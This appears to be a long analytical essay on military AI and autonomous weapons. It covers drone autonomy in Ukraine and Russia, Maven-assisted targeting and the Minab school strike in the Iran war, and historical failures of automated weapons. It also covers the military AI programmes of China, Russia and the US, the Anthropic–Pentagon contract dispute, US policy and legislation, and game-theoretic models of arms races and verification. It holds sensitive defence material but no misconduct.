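In March 2025, Bondar told Nover in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that neither side had "killer robots" on the battlefield yet. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard gave a similar account in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). He described the existing technology as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking, assisted navigation and guidance in the final approach. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, a 2026 article from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, also reports that AI can't yet fully replace the operator.

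Russia may have gone further. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, using a small American-designed computer. On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that had autonomous guidance, and Kryzhanivska writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. This is good evidence that Russia has the capability, but weaker evidence of how it uses it, because autonomous guidance can also mean that a drone flies itself to coordinates a person chose. Investigators can recover the computer from the wreckage, but they may not be able to determine from it whether anyone approved the target.

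Ukrainian developers have the main components of an autonomous weapon too. Software from the company ZIR can detect and classify vehicles and infantry from a kilometre away. To make it autonomous, a developer would mainly have to remove the step in which the pilot confirms the target. A ban on autonomous weapons would have to prevent this small change in software that an army can update overnight.

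### Maven and the war on Iran

AI can also speed up the choice of targets while people keep the final decision, as with the US military's Maven software. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Maven supported almost all of the American strikes, Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US forces, told reporters that AI could do in seconds what once took hours or days, and that people would always decide what to shoot (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

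A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had checked them in parallel, each team would have had about 29 minutes per target. But the United States had spent years compiling lists of targets in Iran, so people may have examined many of them long before the war. This also makes the number of first-day strikes a poor measure of Maven's contribution.

The speed did not bring a quick victory. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, while Iran fought on. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A commander could accept this criticism of strategy and still want Maven, because an enemy with faster targeting would be a serious danger.

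A strike on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, by Newsweek's count. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. It had its own walls, entrances and playground, but the main American target database still listed the site as a military facility. According to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times, an analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a separate tool that did not feed into that database.

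People disagree about how much AI contributed to the Iran school strike. Former military officials told Semafor that human analysts were responsible, because they missed changes in satellite images and did not add public information about the school (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge of the strike, also thought it was an attack on the coordinates given. The Pentagon's own investigators reportedly found a longer chain of failures. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which officials blamed outdated intelligence, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Palantir, which makes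 Maven, replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

These accounts do not necessarily conflict. Maven could have worked as Palantir intended and still passed on a false entry faster than anyone could check it. A slower process might also have missed the error. In 1999, with no AI involved, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA identified the wrong building and the military's databases did not show the embassy's new address. But the visible playground at Minab suggests that a careful look at recent images would have been enough to catch the error there. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026, so outsiders can't tell who looked at what, or for how long.

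Early evidence does not support the common argument that military AI will protect civilians by providing better information. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no sign that early American experiments with Maven in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on the subject, told Newsweek that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

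### How autonomous weapons fail

A rare error in an automated weapon can be deadly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The software had classified the returning aircraft as a missile, the jet's identification signal did not reach the battery, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system had worked largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software.

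Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that war, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000, it would have marked about four friendly aircraft as enemies, almost one for every two real targets. A system that performs very well in tests can therefore be dangerous where real targets are rare. Human supervision helps only if the supervisor has information that the machine lacks and enough time to use it.

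Decoys can fool both people and software. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Phalanx gun on the American frigate USS Jarrett automatically fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an incoming missile, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri. Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS lists decoys among the most pressing problems for automatic target recognition, but also credits AI with spotting some that fool the human eye. Software may learn to recognise one kind of decoy but fail to recognise another. Fog, snow and darkness also make recognition less reliable.

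Changes on the battlefield can make a trained model obsolete. In 2022, a Ukrainian team trained software to recognise Russian vehicles in footage from roadside cameras. After Russian forces left northern Ukraine and the fighting moved to more fixed lines, few vehicles passed the cameras and the models became much less useful. The team had to start again with drone footage, which showed vehicles at different sizes and angles. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects aircraft by sound, needs about a week of recordings to learn to recognise a new type of drone. An enemy that changes its equipment often can keep such systems slightly out of date.

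People make mistakes under pressure too. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. A fair comparison is therefore between a machine and tired people with little time. Machine errors spread differently, however, because every drone with the same software may make the same mistake on the same day.

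Commanders know about these problems, which is one reason Ukrainian forces have a person decide whether to attack. This is based more on practice than on law, since Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. Both armies also use tanks of the same Soviet designs, so a drone that attacks any T-72 it sees could easily hit its own side. Commanders may therefore resist full autonomy to protect their own soldiers, whatever they think of the ethics.

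### What a state would lose by holding back

Automatic missile defence is the hardest form of autonomy to give up, because no person can react fast enough in the last few seconds before impact, and a navy without it would risk losing its ships. Terminal guidance is the next hardest, because it is cheap and would be worth buying even if it worked much less well than its makers say. People can limit the danger of both by confining automatic defences to incoming missiles and drones, and by choosing the targets for terminal guidance themselves.

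If terminal guidance really raises a drone's hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent, it multiplies hits by five, and letting the drone choose its own targets could then add at most a third more hits. There is more to gain where many drones never get close enough to lock on, but better navigation could provide much of that gain while a person still picks the target before launch.

The gain is larger where nobody can pick the target in advance. A mobile missile launcher far behind the front may move after the drone takes off, and a pilot with no radio link cannot redirect the drone to it. An autonomous weapon could search the area for the launcher and attack it. Autonomy would offer a similar advantage by allowing a state to use swarms too large for people to supervise. A state that insists on human approval may have to give up some of these attacks. Whether it can accept that depends on how many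 of its enemy's important weapons are mobile and how well its own software can tell them from other vehicles.

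## How China, Russia and the United States pursue the lead

None of the three powers has ruled out weapons that choose their own targets, but they want military AI for different reasons. The United States leads in most of the underlying technology and fears losing that lead. China hopes AI will help it overtake the US military, which is still stronger than its own. Russia has little chance of leading the world in AI, but it is fighting a large war in which better drones are useful every day.

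### China's plan to overtake

Chinese military writers divide modern warfare into stages. Mechanised warfare depended on engines and armour. "Informatised" warfare, which they watched the United States wage against Iraq in 1991, depends on networks that connect sensors to precise weapons. They expect "intelligentised" warfare to come next, in which AI would help to run everything from supply to targeting, and the side that decided faster and better would win. China's 2019 defence white paper placed this stage "on the horizon". Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the armed forces, called for faster intelligentisation of the military at the Party's 2017 congress, and for faster work on unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities in 2022.

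Some officers have gone further. Chen Hanghui of the Army Command College imagined a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds and commanders have to leave much of it to machines. Chen was speculating, and one officer's essay is weak evidence of the army's plans.

China admitted in its 2019 white paper that its army had not finished mechanising, lagged far behind the world's leading militaries and faced a risk of "technology surprise". These weaknesses help to explain the appeal of AI. Chinese strategists often talk of "overtaking on the bend", the way a slower car might pass a faster one where both have to brake. China would need decades to match American experience with aircraft carriers, submarines and stealth aircraft, but the two countries started on AI at about the same time. Horowitz's theory gives this idea some support, because China has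 less invested than the United States in the old way of fighting.

An army cannot skip the informatised stage, because intelligentised warfare needs the sensors, networks and data that informatised warfare was supposed to supply. Many Chinese experts know this. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology read 59 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2017 to 2022. He reported that the writers worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and AI too unreliable to trust in combat. Those articles are now at least four years old, and Chinese AI has improved greatly since. Better models solve only part of the problem, because they do not protect communications networks from attack.

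China displayed several unmanned weapons at its military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, including combat drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, a very large unmanned submarine called the AJX002, and four-legged robots known as wolves. The parade showed that the machines exist, but not how many military units have them or whether a person has to steer them by radio. That November, China began sea trials of the *Sichuan*, an amphibious assault ship with a catapult that can launch drones.

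Published accounts of the software inside Chinese weapons are no easier to check. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) surveys technical journals, news reports and company material, and lists AI-enabled functions in the DF-26 missile, early-warning radars, H-6N bombers and the GJ-11 stealth combat drone. But arms makers and state media have strong reasons to advertise AI, and "AI-enabled" can describe anything from a minor navigation aid to a weapon that finds its own targets.

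Chinese companies are also adapting commercial models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system for military simulations could assess 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. This figure measures the system's speed, not how closely the scenarios resemble a real war.

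### What holds China back

China has little recent combat experience to check such simulations against. It last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. Chinese developers do not get daily results from the front, as the armies in Ukraine do, so they have to rely on exercises, simulations and other countries' wars. The army's own newspapers complain of "peace disease" and of officers who cannot assess a situation or make decisions under pressure. These weaknesses give China another reason to want software that advises commanders, but they also mean that the officers supervising the software may struggle to notice its mistakes.

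Access to advanced chips is another constraint. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times and agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip. The restrictions make it harder for China to train large models, but the chips that small drones need are cheap and widely available, and China makes most of the world's small commercial drones. Export controls are therefore unlikely to keep China from building autonomous weapons in large numbers.

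The Party's wish for central control could make China either more or less willing to give weapons autonomy. The Party insists on absolute leadership of the armed forces, and political officers share authority with commanders. According to research that Saalman cites, orders in a nuclear campaign would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, to the launch units, bypassing the joint commanders. Leaders who guard their authority this closely may hesitate to let a drone decide whom to attack. But they may also trust software more than their generals, because it does not form factions and can carry their instructions directly to the front. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, after purges had already removed many other commanders.

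Chinese writers share many of Johnson's concerns. The experts in Saalman's survey fear that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, speed up escalation and arms races, blur responsibility for mistakes and lead to the use of nuclear weapons. In July 2025, an article in the army's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, warned that humanoid robots might kill indiscriminately. But a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that better reconnaissance could give distrustful nuclear powers more credible information about each other, and that a state could offset some of the danger by hardening its missile silos.

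The warnings show that Chinese specialists understand the risks, but the warnings have not visibly slowed any programme. Official policy has become vaguer on one point. In 2024 China and the United States agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a Chinese white paper of November 2025 returned to an older, broader phrase about human control of "relevant weapon systems". Saalman takes this as a sign that China's position may change, though it could equally be the habitual wording of a government that says little about its nuclear forces.

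### Russia's ambitions and its industry

In a televised lesson on 1 September 2017, the first day of the school year, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever became the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. He sounded more worried that another country would get there first than intent on dominance, and the setting makes it unlikely that he meant the remark as a threat. Books and articles on military AI constantly quote it, however, usually as proof that Russia has joined a race for dominance.

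Russia was in no position to lead then, and its position is weaker now. Its economy is less than a tenth the size of America's at market exchange rates. Its best-known AI developers, the bank Sber and the technology company Yandex, make competent Russian-language models that trail the best American and Chinese ones. Western sanctions since 2022 have made advanced chips harder and more expensive to buy. The minister for digital development told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the industry's workforce, had left the country that year. In November 2025 Putin ordered a national effort on generative AI and said that Russia must not depend on foreign models, which suggests he was worried that it might already depend on them.

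Russia's earlier military robots were also disappointing. In 2013 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, predicted that fully robotic units able to fight on their own might soon exist. When Russia tested the Uran-9, a small remotely controlled tank, in Syria in 2018, its operators lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for as long as an hour and a half. Among buildings, the radio link worked over only a few hundred metres.

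### What the war changed for Russia

In Ukraine, Russia has advanced furthest with cheap drones, which do not require a world-class AI industry. The V2U drone contained an American-designed computer and many other foreign electronic parts. Russian engineers had to combine these parts, test the drone at the front and produce it in quantity, but they did not have to invent the parts. Russia has also copied how Ukraine organises its forces. Ukraine created a separate military branch for drones in 2024, and Russia announced its own in November 2025. In such cases Russia acts as a fast follower, a state that lets a rival innovate and then quickly copies or adapts the result, although Ukraine followed Russia in adopting fibre-optic drones.

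Autonomy appeals to Russia partly because it compensates for weakness elsewhere. NATO has more modern aircraft, better satellites and far more money, and Russian planners have worried for decades about a precise conventional attack that their air defences could not stop. Drones that need no pilot and resist jamming are a relatively cheap way to threaten air bases, warships and supply depots. They also reduce the need for trained crews, which Russia has been losing in large numbers. Russia's sense of conventional inferiority also drives its reliance on nuclear weapons, including the Poseidon nuclear-powered torpedo and the Perimeter system for ordering retaliation.

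Russian policy documents promise human responsibility but avoid firm limits. In 2022, the defence ministry approved a concept for AI in weapons that kept people responsible for the weapons' use. Russia has nevertheless opposed new international rules, as has the United States, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a report from the UN talks in September 2026.

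These facts help to explain why Johnson names China and "maybe" Russia as states that want to capture the technological lead. Russia has the motive, since its leader has said publicly that leadership in AI matters enormously, but it lacks the companies, chips and money to overtake the United States or China across the whole field. Its more realistic aims are to prevent anyone else from gaining a decisive lead and to excel in a few weapons that suit its circumstances.

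Johnson wrote "maybe" in 2020, and the war in Ukraine has made that look too cautious in one respect. An army can be among the first to use autonomous drones in combat even if its country's chatbots are mediocre. If Ukrainian accounts of Russian drones that select their own targets are correct, Russia may have used them before the United States or China did, and more out of military need than as part of a plan to lead in AI.

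### American plans from the Third Offset to Replicator

The United States began its current effort in November 2014, when Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced what became the Third Offset Strategy. An offset uses better technology to make up for an enemy's greater numbers. American planners relied on nuclear weapons for this in the 1950s, and on stealth and precision weapons from the 1970s. By 2014 China and Russia had accurate missiles of their own, and Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, looked to AI and autonomy for the next advantage.

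Robert Work wanted machines mainly to assist people, except when defending against attacks too fast for people to respond to. He predicted that authoritarian governments would be drawn to full automation because they saw their own people as the weak link. China's case suggests that this was too simple, since a Party that distrusts its officers may not want to hand their authority to a machine it can't fully predict either.

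The next large programme was Replicator, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. It was supposed to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to counter China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, warned of immense technological and personnel challenges. By the August 2025 deadline, the forces had reportedly received hundreds of systems instead of thousands. The Pentagon moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Replicator mostly involved drones that the United States already knew how to build, so the delay arose in buying and fielding them, and delays at that stage can use up an inventor's head start.

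### Any lawful use, and the dispute with Anthropic

The second Trump administration blames much of this slowness on rules. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon must accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Hegseth also argued in the order that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend.

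Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was using, refused to change its contract because it wanted to keep safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, though it did not object to them in principle. The Pentagon replied that it planned neither use and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. When the talks failed in late February, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence work.

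The courts have disagreed about this treatment. In August a federal court in California found one designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

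Small attack drones do not need a model like Claude, and the Pentagon can buy guidance software from many other companies, so the dispute reveals less about autonomous weapons than the headlines suggested. Each side was defending a principle that would apply to future contracts. A supplier that can forbid some uses has a small veto over military policy. Without that veto, the limits on military AI depend on the law and the Pentagon's own rules.

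### Rewriting Directive 3000.09

President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise those rules on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, and told it to review the policy every year. The memorandum promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. It says earlier administrations burdened AI with bureaucracy while competitors fielded "sophisticated autonomous technologies" with little regard for human oversight, but it gives no examples of these technologies.

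NSPM-11 also turned the Pentagon's position in the Anthropic dispute into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system on which the forces depend, or alter it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, subject to temporary waivers. The memorandum demands speed, but it also requires AI to be reliable and controllable and holds commanders accountable for lawful use. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC dismisses its references to civil liberties as lip service. Oddly, the Pentagon had to rewrite the policy that governs autonomous weapons 30 days before the 120-day deadline for officials to propose standard methods for testing AI.

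The existing directive, which Ash Carter issued in 2012 as deputy defense secretary, does not ban autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon revised it in January 2023, Horowitz, who was running the office responsible, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The directive requires realistic testing, a way to stop the weapon, limits on where the weapon operates and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials. A rewrite could shorten the tests, narrow the list of weapons that need senior approval or change what counts as an appropriate level of human judgement.

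Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, objected to the pace in a letter to Hegseth, mainly because he worried about harm to Americans and their allies. Gallego (2026) argued that hastily tested weapons could fire on friendly troops, and that an enemy might trick the weapons into doing so or into killing civilians in an allied country. The ally might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. If he is right, a state that fields an unreliable weapon early could lose more military power than it gains.

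It is hard to judge how much the old rules slowed anyone down. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review, so outsiders cannot confirm the administration's complaint about delay or the critics' belief that the reviews prevent accidents. Replicator's troubles suggest that money, production and training were larger obstacles than the rules, though a slow review could have contributed.

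The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. In July Just Security described the update as still pending, and no rewritten directive seems to have been made public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued something internally. NSPM-11 does not require publication, and part of the new policy is to go in a classified annex.

### A command for autonomous warfare

The administration is also changing who buys and organises drones. In the summer Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to senior leaders (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced a much larger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands direct forces from all the services, either in one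 region, such as the Pacific, or for one kind of task, such as cyber operations. Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the new command.

Oliverio (2026) writes in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the command's main purpose is to overcome a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology. Vincent (2026) obtained a one-page memo of 30 November that sets out the timetable, and describes it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon was to issue guidance to the forces by 4 December and consult Congress about the command's purchasing powers by the end of that month. It plans to send its choice of commander to the president by 7 January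 2027 and have the command begin work by 1 October 2027.

The command's name may be misleading, because its approved mission is to build large numbers of cheap "unmanned capabilities" quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on stopping a drone than the drone costs. A remotely piloted drone serves that purpose as well as one that picks its own targets, so the command could succeed completely while fielding very few autonomous weapons as the directive defines them. But if it builds more drones than the forces have pilots, the pressure to automate will grow.

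Creating a new organisation is a sensible answer to the bureaucratic resistance Horowitz described. Congress did something similar in the 1980s when it created a special operations command over the Pentagon's objections. But the Navy, Army and Air Force will still have most of the people and money, and they could use a separate headquarters as an excuse to treat drones as somebody else's job. A new combatant command also needs legislation. The memo says Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act, but a successor could more easily undo a change made that way.

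Hegseth named the project to create the command after the battle of Agincourt in 1415, where English longbowmen defeated a larger and heavily armoured French army. Vincent points out that France eventually won the war. English archers had already used the longbow to defeat the French at Crécy in 1346, so it is a better example of a lasting military advantage than of a sudden one.

### Congress and the 2027 defence bill

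Congress has tried to speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons and to regulate them in the same bill. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve its draft of the annual defence policy law. Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reported that the draft called for a command for robotics and autonomous systems. Hegseth announced his own more than three months later, so the idea also had support outside the administration.

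The same draft would have turned the main requirements of Directive 3000.09 into law, so that the Pentagon could not drop them on its own. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected its targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. Such records could help investigators establish whether a person had approved an attack. The draft gave an important role to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

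The Senate draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The United States promised in its 2022 nuclear posture review to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions, but a later administration can abandon a promise more easily than it can reverse a law. NSPM-11 rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security along with "associated guidance", which appears to include a similar rule. The Senate draft does not cover the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which another senator had wanted to prohibit.

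The House of Representatives preferred to leave more to the Pentagon, so its version told the department to update its policy on many of the same subjects but was less specific about the content. The House passed that version on 22 July, largely on party lines, while the Senate's remained stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). Negotiators then worked from the House bill and the Senate committee's draft, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the resulting text on 8 December.

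The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on getting drones and autonomous systems into service. They cover standards for autonomous defences against small drones, autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, and a plan for army-style formations built around drones. Both chambers still had to vote on the bill when it came out, and the Senate committee's rules on human control will bind the Pentagon only if the final law includes them.

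### Real leads, feared leads and interests at home

The United States has the best AI models, but China can build far more drones and ships, and American leaders are responding to both facts. Replicator made sense as a response to China's advantage in numbers, whatever China was doing with AI. NSPM-11 relies more on fear, because it cites rivals' progress in autonomy without describing it. The Congressional Research Service reports that some military leaders have similarly argued that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. That argument requires only a belief that competitors will build them, and secrecy makes that belief hard to disprove.

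Domestic interests both speed and slow the American effort. Companies such as Anduril and Palantir profit when the Pentagon buys more AI, and a new command creates senior posts and budgets. But services that prefer crewed aircraft and ships have often delayed unmanned weapons. Competition with China alone is an especially poor explanation for the quarrel with Anthropic. If the Pentagon only wanted a model with fewer restrictions, it could have let the contract lapse and bought one from another company. Officials may have feared that a supplier could switch off a vital system in wartime, but the California court thought they were punishing Anthropic for what it had said.

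China's fear of falling behind is well documented. Its own white paper described the gap, and Saalman reports that Chinese technical journals closely follow American work on swarms and other military AI. This fear is hard to separate from ambition, because a state that wants to overtake a rival will emphasise how far behind it is. Xi has also made technological strength part of his claim to have restored China's greatness, so the programme would probably continue even if the American threat receded. State-owned arms companies have their own interests, but outsiders know much less about their influence than about lobbying in Washington.

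Russia fits Johnson's picture of a contest for leadership least well. Its drone programme answers an immediate military need, and Russia would have good reason to continue it even if Putin knew that the country could never lead in AI. A credible American promise to slow down might reassure Chinese planners who fear a technological surprise, but it would do little to persuade a Russian commander whose drones keep losing contact with their pilots.

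## Why each state arms even when all would gain from restraint

Suppose the United States builds thousands of autonomous drones to help defend Taiwan. Chinese planners see that the same drones could attack ports and missile launchers in China, so China builds more of its own. American planners then take the Chinese drones as proof that they were right to start. This can happen even if neither government wants a war.

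Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) illustrated it with the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet that could protect its shipping, but any fleet strong enough for that could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended. Jervis thought leaders who don't understand the dilemma make it worse. They know their own weapons are defensive and assume the rival knows it too, so they see the rival's response as aggression. The opposite mistake can be just as dangerous. British leaders in the 1930s believed Hitler had only limited grievances, and tried to reassure a government that was planning conquest.

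The dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A Phalanx gun is plainly defensive, since it only fires at things already close to the ship. Small drones are harder to classify, because an army can use the same model to hold a trench or to capture one.

### Two games

Game theory helps show when states in this dilemma can still choose restraint. In both games below, each of two states either fields an autonomous weapon or refrains. The numbers are invented and show how much each state values each outcome.

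| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 3 | 4 |
| It arms and the rival refrains | 4 | 3 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| It refrains and the rival arms | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by arming, whatever its rival does. If the rival refrains, arming brings a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and if the rival arms, it brings 2 instead of 1. Both states therefore arm and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if neither armed. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 whose author reasoned in much the same way about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Russia did nothing, a British line would bring a defensive advantage. If Russia built a line, Britain would be much worse off without one. The author therefore favoured building, and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would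 build.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave to chase a rabbit. In an arms race of this kind, mutual restraint is the best outcome for every state, so none wants to cheat. A state may still arm because it fears that others will.

Let p be the probability that the rival refrains. On average, refraining is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Refraining is at least as good as arming when p is one half or more. If being the only unarmed state were worth 0 instead of 1, p would have to be at least two-thirds, and if it were worth 1.5, one-third would be enough.

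Jervis considered this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. States that can survive being cheated can wait to see what others do before they arm. Nuclear weapons give China, Russia and the United States some of this protection, because a rival with a surprise lead in drones would still face retaliation. A weapon that endangered their nuclear forces would remove that protection.

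Trust is harder among three states than between two. If a state is as badly off facing one armed rival as facing two, and each rival refrains independently with the same probability, that probability must be at least 71 per cent for there to be an even chance that both refrain.

A state can also influence what its rival will do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most competent people at every mental task, is dangerous even for the winner and makes rivals more likely to race. Supporters of a race tend to describe a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which a country has to race whatever its rivals do. In the stag hunt, a government that announces a race lowers its rival's estimate of p and may bring about the behaviour it feared.

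### How soon cheating must come to light

Restraint can survive even in a prisoner's dilemma if the states play it repeatedly. Suppose both refrain from arming until one detects the other cheating, after which both arm permanently. Detecting cheating takes k periods, and each state values the next period at a fraction d of the present one.

For the first k periods the cheater gets 4 instead of 3, for a total gain of 1 + d + … + d^(k−1), which equals (1 − d^k)/(1 − d). From then on it gets 2 instead of 3, for a total loss of d^k/(1 − d). Cheating leaves the state no better off if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which requires d^k to be at least 1/2. With d = 0.9, d^k is 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven, so the other state must discover the cheating within six periods.

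If a period is a year, that limit sounds generous. But if arming alone were worth 6 instead of 4, d^k would have to be at least 3/4, and the limit would fall to two periods. With the original payoffs, a government that cares less about the future (d = 0.8) would restrain itself only if it expected to be caught within three periods. An army that could lose a war this year gives the future very little weight, which helps to explain why Russia and Ukraine keep automating their drones.

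Jervis suggested splitting a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that a cheater would risk the whole relationship for a minor gain. If arming alone brought only 3.5, the limit would rise to ten periods.

If discovery were immediate, k would be zero, and since d^0 is 1, restraint would hold however large the temptation. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, reach the same result in a more elaborate model. If inspection showed perfectly whether a state was complying and revealed nothing else, two states could always find a deal that left both better off, even if they distrusted each other completely.

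States do sometimes sign agreements without anyone checking compliance. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Some of these cases may have been closer to a stag hunt, in which the parties had little wish to cheat. Verification matters most when states are tempted to keep or build a weapon they have agreed to limit.

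### Why autonomy is hard to verify

Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which lets them distinguish fuel for a power station from material for a bomb. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an inspector in an AI data centre would find no comparable physical trace of a forbidden computation.

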